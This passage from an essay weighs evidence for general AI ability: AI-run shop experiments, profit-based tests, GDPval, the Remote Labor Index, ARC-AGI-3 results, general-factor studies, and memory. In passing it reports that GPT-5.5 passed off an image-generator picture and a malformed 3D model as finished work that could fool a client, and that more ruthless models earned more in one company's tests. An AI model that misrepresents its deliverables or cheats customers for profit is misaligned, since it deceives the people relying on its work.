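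Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by another agent, had a more promising start. The title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) refers to the café's first two weeks, when many customers may have come out of curiosity. According to Luna's post, novelty brought some people into the San Francisco shop but would not sustain a three-year lease.

### How much an AGI should be able to earn

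Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI work, proposed in 2023 that a modern Turing test should ask an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to research a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate contracts and sell the result, with people helping only where the law or a bank required it. Suleyman called this ability "artificial capable intelligence" and considered it a stage on the way to AGI rather than AGI itself.

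Luna happened to start with the same amount as in Suleyman's test and lost much of it. This shows that an agent can be far from passing even a much easier test, though the experiment was not an attempt at Suleyman's, and multiplying money is harder with a boutique that pays monthly rent than with a website.

In a more extreme example, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that existing AI is nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human intervention. A critic replied that this is an unreasonable standard for AGI, because almost no human could meet it and the few who can take years. Byrnes answered that he was not defining AGI. He had chosen a task that AI obviously can't do, to show people impressed by exam scores how much ability those exams leave out.

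The critic is right that failing such a test proves little. Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about revolutionary discoveries, and it also applies to Suleyman's $1 million test. Passing would be ambiguous too, because luck plays a large part in business. Suppose an agent has only a 2% chance of reaching $1 million. If its developers run 100 copies, each in an independent market, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. A press release about the winner would look like proof of business skill. A fair test would require reporting every attempt and giving a group of people the same amount of money for comparison.

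Profit is also a questionable measure of intelligence because dishonesty can increase it. According to etailment, Petersson says that more ruthless models made more money in his company's tests, and he regards Luna's kindness to its staff as a good sign. A test that counted only the final balance would rank an agent that cheats its customers above a fair one that earns less.

Byrnes makes another comparison that avoids both problems. He suggests that if people were like current AI, they could do parts of the work of founding a company, but some other intelligent being would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. The test is then how much intervention is needed, and it applies equally to a corner shop and a billion-dollar company. Most competent shopkeepers can go months without anyone reminding them of their own rules. The critic who rejected Byrnes's example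 would probably accept this standard, and already agrees that current systems have severe problems with long-term planning.

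## Whether the ability extends to whole jobs and unfamiliar tasks

Models do well on many separate tasks in coding, law and business planning. They may have one ability that carries over to new work, or many skills that developers trained one by one. The difference matters most for work nobody has tested. Success at coding and legal research is a reason to expect success at, say, town planning if models have one ability, but it is hardly any evidence if their skills are separate. In that case, each new kind of job will need its own training.

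### Tasks from 44 occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built to sample paid work broadly. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each, chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. The 44 occupations include software developers, compliance officers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

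Each task has a request and, usually, some reference files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices and look up the relevant international standards. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with the expert's and chose the better one or called it a tie. They didn't know which was which, although they could sometimes have guessed from the style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Judging quality is also partly a matter of taste, since two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

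Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham.

These figures show how often a model's work beat or tied with an expert's, not how often it was acceptable. If two equally good experts competed and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and score 57% for wins and ties together. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that. But a model can lose a comparison with usable work or win one despite a mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues found that every model they examined sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

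Some of the early losses had little to do with professional knowledge and were, in Firestone's terms, failures of performance rather than competence. For example, more than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Telling it to check its work, partly by looking at the finished pages as images, removed all the squares and helped raise its win rate by five percentage points.

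GDPval leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. The request contains all the context, the model gets one attempt, and nobody answers its questions or changes the requirements halfway through. When the researchers gave a model less context, its results got worse. They also excluded tasks that depend on confidential information, unwritten knowledge or talking to colleagues. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that the models did worse in occupations that involve working out what a client really wants.

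*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to study how progress spreads across over 6,000 text-based job tasks. Models mostly improved gradually on many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. We would expect this pattern if one underlying ability were growing or if companies were training many separate skills at the same time, so it doesn't show which is happening.

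### Projects that a client would accept

Current models look much less capable on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork who had already done the work for a client. The projects include building 3D models of products, animating advertisements, drawing up floor plans and analysing data. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $630.

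An agent gets the original brief and the client's files. Evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent in the first study, in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable's score corresponds to 38 projects, few enough that its true rate on similar work could plausibly be about 12% to 21%.

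Some of the increase came from better working conditions rather than better models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their drafts as a demanding client might. Fable 5 had a larger budget than the other two because it costs more to run, but the three otherwise worked under similar conditions. Its lead over them is therefore better evidence that models have improved than the rise from 2.5% is.

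One project was to redesign a bathroom and provide a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have been fooled, and automated judges have the same difficulty. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent grade the projects, the agent estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators found.

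### Why the two results are so far apart

In February 2026, the best score on GDPval was 74% and the best on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval mostly asks for research and writing, delivered as text or office documents, while the Remote Labor Index mostly asks for visual or audio work. Models are generally weaker with images, sound and 3D shapes than with text, and multimedia projects involve a lot of fiddly detail.

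They also mention that the freelance projects take people about four times as long. Later results count against length as the explanation, even though models fail more often on longer coding tasks. Within the Remote Labor Index, the agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. The agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which takes a skilled person little time, but they could finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software is therefore a poor guide to the length of design project an agent can handle.

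The gap is also wider because of the work each study included. Models are good at programming, but Mazeika and colleagues left out programming for the back end, the part of a website or app that users never see, because evaluators had to be able to inspect each project in a web viewer. GDPval left out work that depends on conversation, where models are probably weaker. Neither percentage is an estimate of the share of all remote work that AI can do.

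A low score on the Remote Labor Index shows that a model can't yet replace the whole freelance market, but it counts much less against the claim that the model is as general as an individual. The index draws on the skills of hundreds of specialists, and most compliance officers would score close to zero on it. The gap is still awkward for the idea of a single transferable ability, since anyone who had one and could match professionals at reports and spreadsheets might be expected to produce at least a passable animation. However, it would be strange to demand this of a person.

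A high score on either benchmark would also not show that a model can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham expect that if models score highly, professionals will delegate more and spend their time on planning and checking, as many programmers now do. Part of a job is noticing what needs doing before anyone has written a brief. Neither benchmark tests this, and the shop agent Luna was poor at it.

### Games without instructions

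Every task in these two benchmarks belongs to a familiar kind of work, so a model may have been trained on similar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 uses games that its designers invented to prevent this. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how they work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

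Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules that the player discovered earlier. Most of the games are private and were designed to differ from the public examples.

The score rewards a player for needing few actions. If a typical successful human takes *h* actions to finish a level and the AI takes *a*, the score for the level is

(h/a)<sup>2</sup>

so an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. An AI can get slightly more than full marks for a level by beating the human figure, but this can't make up for levels it never finished. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths. An agent that finished the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, and then got stuck, would score 10% for the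 game.

At the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. A model that finished only the introductory level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7%. Models that spring were therefore failing at almost everything, including levels meant to be easy.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games describes people collectively. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players. The human figure for each level also comes only from people who completed it. An ordinary person who played the whole set would probably score well below 100%.

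### What Astra's score shows

In September 2026, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. The table shows its scores with the standard harness and with the one that uses OpenAI's memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
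| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with OpenAI's context management and reasoning switched off than at maximum reasoning effort without context management. Keeping track of what had already happened evidently mattered more than extra reasoning about each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With these features, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

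The two columns describe different tests. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which uses ARC-AGI-3 among other benchmarks, treats even a change in how a harness describes or displays the game as a new test environment, and keeps these details fixed when comparing agents. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch report compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

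OpenAI's features contain no strategy for any game, and Astra did well on nearly all of the games, which suggests that the features aren't hidden help. In earlier experiments, researchers built a special harness around a few of the public games, and its strategies helped only where they fitted the game. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without the harness and 97.1% with it. On a different game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

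With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it eventually won. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, roughly 20 times what the foundation paid a human tester per game.

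In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and which steps it still had to carry out. When another harness let it run code, it wrote small programs to predict what would happen in a maze game with guards, added new ones as it discovered new rules, and checked their predictions against what happened on screen. This is hard to describe as recalling an answer, and it is close to what Chen and colleagues mean by a world model, since the programs can predict the result of a move Astra has not made yet.

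ARC Prize still didn't call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and when it launched ARC-AGI-3 it said that a perfect score would not prove this ability. Its objection that the games are closed and rule-bound applies especially to jobs. A person who takes over a failing restaurant, for example, can't try a new menu and then undo the effects if it fails.

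Another reason for caution is that models may have practised on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers had probably trained models on puzzles resembling the foundation's two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning without having been given it. A company could likewise generate thousands of small games without instructions and train a model on them. The model would then have practised working out unexplained games, even though the private games themselves were new to it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, but its training data are secret.

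The same paper made the stronger claim in the spring that models can automate work only in fields where they already have enough knowledge and where training can check the answers exactly, whereas human reasoning "is not bound by domain knowledge". This overstates the contrast with people, because a brilliant chess player may reason badly about tax law. The claim about models also looks weaker after Astra. If Astra had no special training on such games, it reasoned successfully in a field it barely knew. If it did have such training, the old explanation still holds, but the trained skill was broad enough to cover dozens of games with different rules.

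### A general factor in the scores

Psychologists have faced a similar question about people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single score for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people across all the tests. It usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

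Researchers have applied the same method to AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early example, notes that until recently there had been too few capable models to compare. Ilić and Gignac compared many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) repeated the analysis with newer data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covered fewer models but followed them over time.

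| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

On this evidence, the general factor is stronger in models than in people. But we should expect a strong factor even if the models' skills are unrelated. Suppose a company trains a model on ten unrelated skills, then trains its next model on ten times as much data for each. The newer model will beat the older one on all ten tests, and a single factor will explain nearly all the difference. Similarly, pupils at a well-funded school may do better at both French and geography without French lessons teaching them any geography.

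*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tests part of this objection by correcting for the tendency of later models to score higher. The factor then explains 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so the passage of time is only part of the explanation. The correction doesn't remove the effects of companies' different budgets or of their training on much the same internet text. Ilić and Gignac suggested that their factor might be better called achievement than intelligence, since it resembled accumulated knowledge more than skill with new problems.

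The 2026 paper also argues that models are becoming more specialised. Among models released from September 2024, one factor explained only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks, down from 92% in an earlier group. But the newer group contained only four models, so chance alone could produce a change of this size. The paper also reports that once it had subtracted the general factor, scores on different tests were on average negatively correlated, at −0.24, as if models that were better at one thing were worse at others. But the subtraction itself would produce almost the same number, because any test on which a model is above its overall level has to be balanced by others on which it is below. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation has to be close to −0.25.

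A general factor also can't reveal a weakness that all the models share, because it describes only differences between them. This limit matters more for the question of AGI. If every model scored zero on a test of learning from last week's mistakes, the scores wouldn't vary, so the test would have no effect on the factor. Models can therefore show a very strong general factor and still be much better at some abilities than others.

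Dhar and colleagues think the search for an underlying intelligence is unnecessary. They compare three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", another perfects two of the sports, and the third improves average performance across all three. They argue that a general system needs only the last approach. This is a good reason not to require a single ability in a definition of AGI, but predicting how well the robot will play tennis still requires knowing whether anything it learned from badminton carries over.

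### Whether training on code helps with other reasoning

The best way to find out whether a skill transfers is to train a model on it and see what else improves. Researchers have mostly tried this with code, because programs spell out long chains of exact steps. In 2023, Yingwei Ma and colleagues trained models with and without code at different stages. Mixing code with ordinary text in the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, improved reasoning on other kinds of problems with almost no harm to other abilities. Adding code only in the later stage, when a model learns to follow instructions, had narrower benefits.

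A 2024 study by Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere also found that including code in the first stage of training improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% compared with training on text alone. This is a relative gain, so a score of 50 would rise to about 54. Performance on code rose twelvefold. Some of what a model learns from programming therefore transfers to other tasks, but most of the benefit is in programming.

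Both studies used small models by today's standards, and neither tested the long trial-and-error training that has since made models so good at coding. Current benchmark scores can't show whether that training helps with other work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that scores on a coding test had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on a hard test of general knowledge, but correlated strongly with scores on simple arithmetic problems. These correlations are suggestive at best, since they come from finished models that differ in many other ways. A convincing experiment would train two copies of the same large model, one with the extra coding practice and one without, then test both on legal and business tasks.

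The experiments with esoteric programming languages come closer to testing transfer in a current model. GPT-5.4 applied its knowledge of one language to another by using Python to generate the unfamiliar code, but both tasks were still programming.

### Learning that lasts

Joscha Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet is about how efficiently models learn. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words, about 50,000 times fewer. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because people also learn from what they see and touch, and no person learns as many languages and subjects as Llama. Even so, a teenager can learn to drive or wait tables from an amount of practice that would be negligible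 in a model's training.

Chen and colleagues reply that slow learning doesn't make a skill less real. A pianist who needed 20 years to master a sonata plays it no worse than one who needed five. This is a good answer when the question is whether a model can already do a task, such as finding the law on a finance lease. It is much weaker when the task depends on something hardly anyone has written down. A new clerk in a small firm may learn from a dozen examples how the owner likes invoices handled and which customers always pay late. A system that needs a million examples can't master this, because that many will never exist.

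LLMs can also learn from examples in the prompt, which partly answers this objection. Astra did this well in its games, working out new rules from fewer actions than most of the successful human players needed. That comparison counts only moves in the game, so it leaves out both what Astra learned in training and the years of experience the human players brought.

What a model learns this way is normally lost when the conversation ends, because its numerical settings don't change. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. The usual remedy is a harness that saves notes, searches old records or condenses a long history into a summary for later use.

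These tools helped a lot in 2026. Astra scored higher with OpenAI's context features, and on the games and effort settings where it succeeded both with and without them, the features made it more than three times as fast and halved the text it processed. In Anthropic's office shop, better records of stock and customers helped reduce the losses.

But a stored fact is useful only if the agent looks for it at the right moment. Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while an employee was repeatedly late. A good manager usually wouldn't need to search for the policy, because the third late arrival would remind them of it. Summaries have a related weakness, because whoever writes one has to guess what will matter later and may leave out a detail that seems trivial in March but explains a problem in June.

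Astra's results also don't measure improvement from one task to the next, the kind of learning that matters most in a job. Its memory lasted for only one game at a time, so the score doesn't show whether playing 29 games improved its thirtieth. People usually improve with that much practice. To test whether an agent does too, researchers could give it several months of related work, let it keep any notes, and compare its last month with its first. A newly hired person could do the same work for comparison. Vending-Bench covers enough simulated time, but it reports how much money the agent ends up with, and an agent could make a steady profit for a year without improving.
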